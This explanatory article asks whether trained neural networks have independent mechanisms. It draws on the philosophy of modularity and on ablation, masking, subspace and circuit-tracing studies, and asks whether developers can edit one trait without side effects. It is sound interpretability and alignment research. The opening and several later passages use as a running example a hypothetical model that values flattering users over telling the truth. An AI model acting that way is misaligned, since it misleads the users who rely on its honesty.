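# Do trained neural networks have independent mechanisms, and does alignment depend on it?

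## What separate mechanisms would be, and why alignment might need them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that works from a very large set of numbers, adjusted by a training procedure, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems act on the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of this work involves changing a trained model after developers find that it does something they do not want.

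Suppose a model is useful in most respects but values pleasing the user above telling the truth. Whether its developers can change that value alone depends on how the network produces the behavior. If one part of the computation makes the model flatter people and does nothing else, the developers can remove it and keep the rest. If that part also helps the model work out what a user wants, removing it will make the model worse at understanding requests.

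A *mechanism* is a part of a network's computation that does one identifiable job, whether or not it is in one place. It is *independent*, or *separately modifiable*, if someone can change or remove it with little effect on the network's other functions. Otherwise it is *entangled* with them. A *side effect* is an unintended change in behavior caused by an edit to the network.

Side effects are a particular worry with large models because nobody has a full list of what such a model does. If developers reduce a model's flattery and damage its arithmetic in the process, they will probably notice, since they test arithmetic. But they will not notice if the edit also makes the model more willing to help with fraud and no test covers fraud. Some safety measures, such as limiting which files a model may open, work the same regardless of what happens inside the network. A plan to correct a finished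 model one trait at a time, however, assumes that each trait can be changed without changing the others.

### How a network holds what it has learned

A network computes in *layers* of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its *activation*. Weights stay fixed while the model runs, while activations change with the input.

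Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and measures the error in the output. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. These steps repeat many times. *Fine-tuning* adjusts a model that already works by training it further in the same way on a smaller set of examples. Because the error depends on the network's output, training does not directly reward the network for keeping what it learns about different subjects separate. Each step can also change nearly every weight, so training on one subject may alter weights used for another.

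Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A feature often appears as a pattern across many neurons rather than in a single neuron of its own. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations at any moment are a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The working hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Some features may not fit this hypothesis. A set of directions spans a *subspace*.

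The idea of separate mechanisms suggests two operations. *Ablation* means removing a neuron, a direction or a component of the weights to see what stops working. *Steering* means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its behavior.

### Two neurons, then three features

Very small cases show what can go wrong with both operations. In one such case, a layer of two neurons carries two quantities, a and b. The first neuron holds a + b and the second holds a − b. Later layers can recover both quantities exactly, since half the sum of their values is a and half the difference is b. For example, if a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2.

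| Edit | First neuron | Second neuron | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablate the first neuron | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Ablate the second neuron | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either neuron disrupts both quantities, so a researcher who tried only single neurons would conclude that a and b are entangled. But a raises both neurons equally, so it lies along the direction (1, 1), while b lies along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Removing everything along (1, 1) sets a to zero and leaves b unchanged, so the two quantities can be separated by direction, though not by neuron.

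The directions that represent different features in a network need not be at right angles. Suppose two features have unit-length directions u and v, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Steering one unit along u then increases the projection on v by 0.6. A later layer that reads the second feature from that projection will respond as if 0.6 units of that feature had been added.

An editor who knows both directions can instead take the step (u − 0.6v)/0.64, which increases the projection on u by one and leaves the projection on v unchanged. This step is 1.25 units long instead of one, and the required length grows as the directions become more similar, reaching about 3.2 units at a cosine of 0.95. Longer steps move the activations further from their values in training, so the network's later layers may behave unpredictably. The editor also has to know about v and every other direction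 that overlaps with u.

Compensation fails altogether when the same two dimensions hold three features. This arrangement is called *superposition*: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The directions sum to zero, so the three projections also sum to zero, whatever the activations are. Any step that raises one projection by one therefore lowers the sum of the other two by one. A different linear readout would not help, because a linear map from two numbers cannot recover three amounts that vary freely. When all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the layer holds the same two zeros as when none is present.

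Such an arrangement can still work well because many features rarely occur together. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The layer can therefore represent three features in two dimensions, provided they appear one at a time. If two appear together at strength 1, the recovered value for each is only 0.5.

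The same condition applies to edits. Ablating the first feature's direction lowers the second feature's reading from 1 to 0.75 on an input that contains only the second feature. A more careful edit ablates that direction only when the first feature's reading is positive. This leaves the second feature's reading unchanged when it appears alone, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 when the two features appear together.

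### A matter of degree

Whether the first feature can be modified separately therefore depends on the edit and on the inputs, so a usable definition has to specify both.

Take a target function T, such as flattering the user, and let O stand for everything else the network does. Choose a range of inputs D and a way to measure how far two outputs differ. For a given edit, compare two averages:

- intended change = average over D of the difference between T before and T after
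- side effect = average over D of the difference between O before and O after

T is separately modifiable over D to the degree that some edit produces a large intended change with a small side effect. If an edit changed 90% of a model's flattering answers and 2% of its other answers, most people would call flattery separable, but they would not if it changed 30% of the other answers. A figure of 2% measured on short questions in English is also weak evidence about long tasks or other languages, which need their own measurements.

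Because separability requires only that "some edit" work, one clean edit is enough to establish it over the inputs tested. A messy edit is much weaker evidence of entanglement, since a better edit may exist, as it did when the researcher ablated neurons instead of removing a direction. A claim of entanglement needs support from a wide search that finds no clean edit, or from a proof like the one for three features in two dimensions.

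In psychology, Sternberg (1999) called two parts of a mental process "separately modifiable" if one experimental factor changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A. Sternberg cautioned that when the only available measure reflects the whole process, the experimenter usually also has to test an assumption about how the parts combine to produce that measure. A language model's overall benchmark score is such a measure, so it may hardly change if an edit improves one skill and damages another.

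### Three claims about independence

People who say that a network has independent mechanisms may mean quite different things by it. A block sliding down a ramp helps to keep them apart. It is the opening example of Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, an influential statement of the view that mechanisms consist of separately changeable parts. If the ramp tilts at an angle φ, the block's acceleration is

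g sin φ − μ g cos φ

where g is the strength of gravity and μ expresses how much the two surfaces grip. Greasing the ramp changes μ and leaves the pull of gravity alone. Moving the ramp to a weaker gravitational field changes g, but friction remains the same fraction of the force that presses the block against the ramp. Now imagine networks that learn to predict the acceleration.

1. *The world has independent mechanisms.* In this case it does. Some researchers hold that it generally does, a thesis known as the principle of independent causal mechanisms.
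2. *The network has learned them.* It may not have. A network that saw only one dry ramp on Earth can fit a single curve from angle to acceleration, and nothing in its data distinguishes gravity from friction. Its predictions will fail on a greased ramp.
3. *The network stores them in parts that an editor can change alone.* This can be false even of a network that has learned both mechanisms perfectly.

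The last claim can fail if a network stores two weights, 9.8 to multiply sin φ and 4.9 to multiply cos φ. An editor can model a greased ramp by lowering the second weight, but modeling a ramp on the Moon requires lowering both weights by the same factor. Changing only the weight on sin φ would combine the Moon's gravity with friction calculated for Earth. Suppose a second network instead stores g as 9.8 and μ as 0.5 and multiplies them when it needs the product. An editor can then model the ramp on the Moon by changing only g. Before any editing, the two networks give identical predictions at every angle, so no test of their predictions could show which is which.

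Success on new surfaces would be good evidence that a network has learned about friction, but it would not show how the network stores that knowledge. The method of storage is what matters to a developer who wants to change one value in a finished model.

### Must causes come apart?

If every causal system consisted of parts that can be changed independently, a trained network would too, and researchers would only have to find those parts. Philosophers of science have debated this premise, called modularity, since the late 1990s.

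According to Woodward, it must be possible in principle to change the behavior of one component of a mechanism without interfering with the others. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. According to the accepted model, a regulatory gene produces a protein that blocks the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables this protein. When biologists replace the regulatory gene with a mutant that doesn't make the protein, the cell produces the enzymes all the time. The model predicts this result if the replacement doesn't change how the enzyme genes work. A rival model, in which lactose switches the enzyme genes on directly, does not. Woodward adds that if every change to one supposed part changes how another part works, the investigator has divided the mechanism into the wrong parts.

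Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, tied this kind of independence to the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. An example in Woodward (2008), *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, illustrates their reasoning. Suppose that Y = aX and Z = bX + cY. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX, where d = b + ac. The original and rewritten pairs of equations both fit every observation of the undisturbed system. But if a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, then d = 7, and the two pairs give different predictions when someone forces Y to zero. The original pair gives Z = X, while the rewritten pair still gives Z = 7X. If the original is right, the rewritten version has merged two causal routes into one number. Woodward concludes that, among descriptions that fit the data equally well, the modular one gets the causes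 right.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright denied that causal systems must be modular, with parts that can each be changed without disturbing the others. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) describes a toaster in which one lever both pushes up the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster works as designed, only the lever can move the rack, and moving the lever also affects the circuit. Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that nobody can reach one step of its operation without disturbing all of them. If modularity held everywhere, either no one could build such a device or its inner steps would not be causes, and Cartwright finds both conclusions odd. Cartwright attributes part of modularity's appeal to wishful thinking, because modular systems are easier to investigate.

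Another of Cartwright's examples, a carburettor, is closer to a neural network. Pearl (2007) quotes it at length in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*. The shape of a single chamber fixes several of the laws that govern the flow of air and fuel, so an engineer who changes the shape to alter one law also alters others. Carburettors are deliberately designed this way because giving each causal connection its own physical part would be "incredibly wasteful of space and materials". A layer in superposition saves resources in much the same way.

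Woodward responds to Cartwright's toaster example by pointing out that anyone can unbolt the rack. Cartwright had anticipated this reply, arguing that the bolts are part of the design that makes it this toaster, not another cause operating inside it. Woodward answers that it doesn't matter whether the result is still the same toaster, because the rack now moves without the lever and modularity requires nothing more. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded gaps in their original argument on a related question, what modularity implies for statistics, and rebuilt the argument.

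Woodward's treatment of shared parts matters more for networks than the toaster example does. Suppose that some neurons in a brain serve two tasks. Damaging those neurons harms both tasks, but each task probably also uses neurons of its own, and damaging those would harm only that task. If two tasks used exactly the same neurons, Woodward would say that there is one mechanism with two functions. This keeps his definition intact but doesn't help a developer who wants to remove one of the functions. If flattery and the ability to read a user's wishes turn out to be one mechanism, the developer can't remove the flattery and keep the ability. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright similarly objects that Woodward's account never counts a factor as a cause if nothing could possibly change it on its own, even if it passes other usual tests for a cause.

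Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose mathematics of causation both camps discuss, describes how to intervene on one thing without changing what it shares with others. Two falling objects are subject to the same gravitational acceleration, g, and nobody can alter g for only one of them, but a person can catch one while the other keeps falling. Pearl calls this overruling an equation. Similarly, a filter can delete a language model's flattering sentences before the user sees them. But the model still tends to flatter, just as gravity still pulls on the object in the hand, and the tendency may appear in a form the filter misses. Overruling is enough if the developers only need to change the model's output, but not if they need to change its values.

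By 2008 Woodward had softened the general claim, suggesting that modularity might be a default assumption that is reliable in many typical circumstances but not all. There is little obvious reason to count trained networks as typical. Engineers design many machine parts to work the same way wherever they are installed. Gradient training doesn't require this, and limited space favors using the same components for several mechanisms. However, if the mechanisms in the world are separable, copying that separation may be an efficient way for a network to model them. Neither consideration establishes whether a particular model has separate mechanisms.

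Unlike with a sealed device, a researcher can set any weight or activation in a network to any value. This makes changeability "in principle" almost too easy to satisfy, because some setting of a large enough network's weights would produce nearly any change a developer might want without side effects. The developer needs an edit that somebody can actually find, starting from the existing network, and that holds up on inputs beyond those used to find it. Only experiments can show whether there is one. A diagram of a language model with a box marked "honesty" therefore needs evidence that someone could change that box and leave the others alone. Woodward made a similar demand of psychology, where diagrams of the mind as a set of labeled boxes rarely come with convincing evidence of this kind.

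## Removing parts of a network and checking what else breaks

Brain researchers' standard evidence of this kind is the *double dissociation*, in which damage to one region harms one function but spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Either half alone is weak evidence. If an injury harms a patient's arithmetic but spares reading, arithmetic may be the more fragile skill, which any injury would harm first. A different injury that harms reading but spares arithmetic rules that explanation out.

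The test is easier to run on an artificial network, because a researcher can remove a part exactly, measure the effect and put the part back. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two functions, A and B, and a measure for each, such as accuracy on addition and accuracy on multiplication.
2. Choose the unit of removal: neurons, weights or subspaces.
3. On one set of data, find the units that A needs and the units that B needs.
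4. Ablate A's units and run the network. Then restore them and do the same with B's units.
5. After each ablation, measure both functions on data that played no part in step 3.

Step 3 usually means searching a huge number of possible splits, and some will look good by luck on the examples used in the search. Step 5 uses fresh data to guard against this.

### Neurons, weights or subspaces

Neurons are the simplest unit to remove. There are far fewer ways to divide up neurons than weights, so if a split by neurons passes the test, it is less likely to have passed just because the search had many splits to choose from. But a split by neurons misses functions that can be separated only by direction, such as a and b in the two-neuron example.

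In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) prefer to search over weights rather than neurons. They argue that neurons can be just "wires" that carry signals for several functions, while the weights do the computing. Searching over weights also requires no assumption about which neurons matter. But a search that can keep or drop each weight individually may build a function that the trained network didn't have.

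Subspaces can separate functions that share all their neurons. But the directions can vary continuously, so this search also has a lot of freedom. A newer approach divides the weights into components that don't have to correspond to individual weights.

### Clusters of connected neurons

Some early attempts to find parts in ordinary trained networks looked only at the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, with the size of the weight (ignoring its sign) as the strength of the link. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into 12 clusters, aiming for strong links within clusters and weak links between them. The measure of success, the normalized cut or *n-cut*, adds up one fraction for each cluster:

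n-cut = sum over clusters of (strength of links leaving the cluster ÷ total link strength of the cluster's neurons)

A network with a low n-cut is *clusterable*. If the links of 12 equal clusters were spread evenly over the whole network, eleven-twelfths of each cluster's link strength would go to other clusters, and the n-cut would be 11. Simple networks with random starting weights had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, and most of them had lower n-cuts after training.

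Unequal weights can lower the n-cut regardless of how they are arranged, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. Six large image classifiers were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results. In an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled versions. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

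Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters come from separate computations by training networks on images with two digits side by side. In one version, the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could benefit from processing the halves separately. In the other version, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their n-cuts were no lower. They also found ways to make simple networks more clusterable during training with little loss of accuracy.

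A cluster is defined by how its units are connected, and it may not correspond to any function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a functionally modular system. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore removed each cluster's units one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

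The clusters ranked among the most damaging groups to remove more often than chance would predict. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the average cluster also mattered more than a random group. In ResNet18, another image classifier, the average cluster mattered slightly less, so the above-chance result came from a minority of important clusters. Hod and colleagues also checked whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others. It mostly did not, and the damage was often more even across classes than when they removed random neurons. Filan (2024) likewise concluded in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that some of the groups clustering finds, but not all, matter to performance and respond to related features.

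These experiments began with the network's connections and then tested for a function. Even their positive results are not double dissociations, because the experiments were not designed to separate two functions specified in advance.

### Masks that switch off weights

Csordás and colleagues started with a function and looked for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network's weights, gave each one an on-off switch, and trained only the switches on examples of that function. This training rewarded correct answers and penalized switches that stayed on, so weights the function didn't need were switched off. The final switch settings are a *mask*, and the weights it keeps are the candidate module. Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps everything else. The switches have to end up fully on or fully off, because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes.

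They tested for two properties. A network *specializes* if it uses different weights for different functions. It *reuses* a module if it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

To test for specialization, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and requested the other, a plain feedforward network tended to perform the operation it still had. An LSTM, which processes its input over several time steps, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that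 its two operations were more intertwined. The researchers saw some tendency to specialize, but cautioned that it might be too weak to stop changes to one operation from disturbing the other.

To test whether networks reuse modules, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each. One adding module would be enough for both. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights that the masks had assigned to each sum. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

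| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM shows an almost perfect double dissociation, yet both of its parts do the same job. It learned addition twice.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network learns two adders because routing is difficult. To use one adder for both sums, it must bring c and d to the adder in the same format as a and b, then send the answer to a different place. An ordinary network has no separate machinery for moving information, so the weights that move a number also transform it. Learning a second adder next to c and d is apparently easier than learning to deliver them unchanged to the first one.

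Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They gave the network a new first layer for each task, which could have undone the scrambling and allowed the later layers to be reused. But the network still shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones.

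Duplication causes a different problem for developers than entanglement does. A developer who edits the adder for a + b will see no side effects on c + d, but won't have changed how the network adds in general. If a model had learned to flatter users separately in conversation and in code review, an edit found by studying conversations could show no side effects and still leave the flattery in code review.

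The answer also depends on whether the units studied are weights or neurons. When Csordás and colleagues trained weight masks on CIFAR-10 with one image class left out, accuracy fell sharply on that class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights exclusive to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Clusters of neurons had shown almost no such specialization for particular classes. The networks and search methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that functions can share neurons while using some weights of their own.

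### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Addition and multiplication are separate tasks that share a network. Alignment usually involves functions that work together to produce one answer, and these may be harder to separate. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the parts of a single task. They trained networks to pick the exception among four images, where the other three followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could learn the combined pattern as one template, or it could detect *inside* and *contact* separately and combine the answers, an arrangement the researchers call *structural compositionality*. Other tasks involved the number of shapes or, for a small language model, whether a subject and its verb were both singular or both plural.

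For each subtask, such as detecting contact, they trained a mask to find as small a subnetwork as possible that could do it, and then ran two tests. The subnetwork alone should do better on its own subtask than on the other. With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should do better on the other subtask.

The first test succeeded for all 16 combinations of network, task and subtask. In the ablation test, the results leaned in the expected direction, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 16. A double dissociation requires both subtasks to pass in the same kind of network, which happened for two of the eight pairs of network and task. Most of these results come from three trained networks, so a failure to reach significance is weak evidence of entanglement. On one task, ResNet50, an image classifier, seemed to detect contact in a small separate subnetwork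 but to spread the detection of number more widely.

Lepori and colleagues also ran a control that shows why the ablation test matters more. They trained masks on networks with random weights. The masks still isolated subnetworks that could do one subtask and not the other, because a large enough set of random weights contains many functions by accident. Removing these subnetworks did not produce the expected pattern. In random versions of ResNet50, accuracy on both subtasks fell to the level of guessing. A subnetwork that performs a function when isolated may therefore have no role in the full network.

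Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from the random control. The control is reassuring for the others, but the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers tried up to 24 mask settings for each trained network and subtask and kept the one with the best ablation score on validation data. They then applied the same settings to the random networks instead of running a separate search for them.

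Language models pretrained on general text before training on these tasks split more reliably than models trained from scratch. This is encouraging because developers also pretrain large language models this way. But the model tested had only four layers, and pretraining made no clear difference for images.

### Subspaces that neurons hide

Masks can remove only whole weights, so they may miss computations that run along directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared splits by neuron and by direction within one framework. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix Q and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and a remainder. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and reverse the multiplication. Three kinds of Q give three levels of separation:

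- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so the functions must occupy different neurons.
- An *orthogonal* matrix rotates the activations, so the functions may share neurons but must lie in perpendicular subspaces.
- An *invertible* matrix may also stretch and shear the activations, so the subspaces may meet at other angles.

Each level includes the ones before it. If two neurons hold a + b and a − b, a and b can't be separated at the permutation level but can be at the orthogonal level. Separating two features whose directions have a cosine of 0.6 requires the invertible level.

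The matrix's *condition number* is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. For two unit directions with cosine c, the matrix that separates them has a condition number of √((1 + c)/(1 − c)). This is 2 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 6.2 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as the directions become parallel. The researchers discourage high values because a matrix with a very high condition number can separate almost anything in theory but greatly magnifies small errors.

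They applied the method to small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. They trained Q together with two simple readouts so that the answers to task A could be read from block A alone, and the answers to task B from block B alone. This objective does not directly require that ablating one block leave the other block's task unharmed. The researchers did periodically measure how much ablating each block harmed that block's own task, and they kept the best split. They then ran the whole network on 500 new trials per task, with one block ablated at every time step.

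One set of networks saw noisy evidence about both motion and color and had to judge one or the other, depending on a signal. The averages over ten networks at the invertible level were:

| Ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The *double dissociation index* summarizes such results as the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative values set to zero. Here it is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing already gives 50% accuracy, even a perfect split would score only about 0.37 on this task, not 1. Splits by neuron and by rotation scored close to zero. Ablating the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks about equally, so the networks also relied on information that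 belonged to neither task alone.

A second set of networks learned 11 tasks each. The researchers chose two that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used an activation rule called softplus, a smoothed version of replacing negative numbers with zero. Others used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on all 11 tasks, but their scores on the index differed:

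| Level of split | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by their activity in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for a split by neuron raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Anyone who had tested only neurons would have called the tanh networks entangled, as earlier researchers did. The score of 0.47 is the best among several subspace sizes and limits on the condition number. Reporting the best score is a fair way to show that some edit works, but not what a typical attempt would achieve.

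The flexibility of the matrix alone does not explain the dissociation in the motion and color networks. Saha and colleagues tested this by comparing matrices trained on the real answers, which scored 0.261, with two controls. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.

Pairs of tasks that share a computation also failed to separate. When the researchers paired the comparison of two stimuli with a version that added a delay, the best score was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Pairing it with a version that required ignoring some of the stimuli gave almost the same result. These failures make the method more credible, but they are discouraging for alignment, because flattering a user and understanding what the user wants probably have more in common than the two tasks that did separate.

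### Vision and language models

The abstract of the same paper also reports that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". The experiments on these models, in both the main text and the appendix, tested retrieval and did not involve ablation. The discussion describes testing behavior after removing a subspace as a natural next step.

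For language, the researchers trained Q to place sentences with the same meaning close together in one subspace (the semantic one) and sentences with the same grammatical structure close together in the other (the syntactic one). They then looked up the nearest neighbors of new sentences in each subspace. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a split by neuron gave neither subspace an advantage. With an invertible matrix, the semantic subspace found the correct grammatical match about 5% as often as the syntactic subspace did, and the syntactic subspace found the correct paraphrase about 21% as often as the semantic one.

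The results were similar in vision models. In Swin-Base, an image's neighbors in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbors in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5. When the researchers split the model by neuron instead, both ratios were close to 1. When they shuffled the content and style labels, the advantage almost disappeared, even with an invertible matrix. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, however, content and style hardly separated at any level.

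Retrieval shows that a subspace contains information about one property and little about the other, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that subspace. In the motion and color networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion evidence, and another did about as well for color. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A developer who erased the style subspace of a vision model might likewise find that the model still recognized styles, or that it lost something else. The language results have the same limitation, and they come from GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards.

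### From one pair to a whole model

Even a perfect double dissociation provides evidence about only the two functions tested. A model with 1,000 functions has 499,500 such pairs. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to more than two functions at once.

Testing every pair would still not be enough, because functions can separate in pairs but not as a group. The three features that share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, are an example. On inputs that contain only the first two features, an invertible matrix recovers both strengths exactly. Either strength can then be set to zero without changing the other, so the double dissociation is perfect. The same is true of any other pair.

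The edit that removes the first feature also changes an input that contains only the third, at strength 1. The third direction equals minus the first plus minus the second, so in the editor's coordinates this input is −1 of each. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves −1 times the second direction. In a later layer that computes projections and discards negative ones, the third feature will then register at half its proper strength. The first feature will also register at strength 0.5, although it was absent from the input and the edit was supposed to remove it. A researcher who tested only the first two features would have recorded no side effects.

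## Tracing circuits to find shared and duplicate parts

Researchers use ablation tests to look for parts that separate two functions. In circuit tracing, they start with one behavior and look for its *circuit*, the full set of connected parts that produces it. By comparing circuits, they can also see which parts several behaviors share and which jobs a network does in more than one place.

Most of this work is on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these vectors using *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP blocks*, which are made of ordinary neurons and process each token separately. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, or *logit*, for every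 possible next token. A higher logit makes that token more likely.

### Copying activations between two runs

The basic method, *activation patching*, uses pairs of prompts:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If Mary is the giver, it should continue with "John".
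2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one part's activation with the one saved from the second run.
4. Measure how far this moves the answer from "Mary" toward "John".
5. Repeat for every part and keep those with large effects.
6. Ablate everything else and measure how well the remaining circuit does the task.

The last step gives the circuit's *faithfulness*:

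faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Some studies just divide the circuit's score by the model's. Researchers often ablate a part by replacing its activation with its average over many prompts instead of with zero, because later parts may depend on its usual level.

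A patched head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. *Path patching* separates these routes by sending the changed activation to one chosen part while keeping activations along the other routes at their original values. Researchers can then trace the circuit backward from the answer, one connection at a time.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In the best-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

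For the second prompt in each pair, the researchers used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. Working backward from the answer, they found three main groups of heads:

- *Name movers*, near the end of the network, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.
- *Inhibition heads*, a little earlier, keep the name movers from attending to "John". When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers attended to "John" more.
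- *Duplicate detectors*, earlier still, act at the second "John". They register that the name has appeared before and pass on its earlier position.

The circuit detects the repeated name, then suppresses it, then copies the remaining one. It has 26 heads, including some that lower the correct name's logit. With all other heads ablated, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's average logit difference.

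If this account is right, the model should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

The circuit covers only attention heads, and the researchers left the MLP blocks in place. When they instead removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

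### Parts that take over after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Eight other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, then had the largest direct effect on the answer.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could favor networks with backup parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

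Part of the recovery came from attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it.

A developer who ablates the heads that produce flattery could run into the same problem and find that most of the flattery remains. Searching the intact model might not reveal the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the eight known backups among GPT-2 small's other heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above a non-backup only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the name movers were ablated raised this to 94%. A developer should therefore repeat the search after each ablation.

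Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied this signal gradually instead of deleting it. At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At 0, it sits halfway between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer:

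contribution = own + γ × dose

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the main signal is absent. If the slope γ is negative, the unit is a *counterweight*, meaning its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. If the unit were a backup that switches on only when needed, its contribution would instead stay flat until the signal was nearly gone. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

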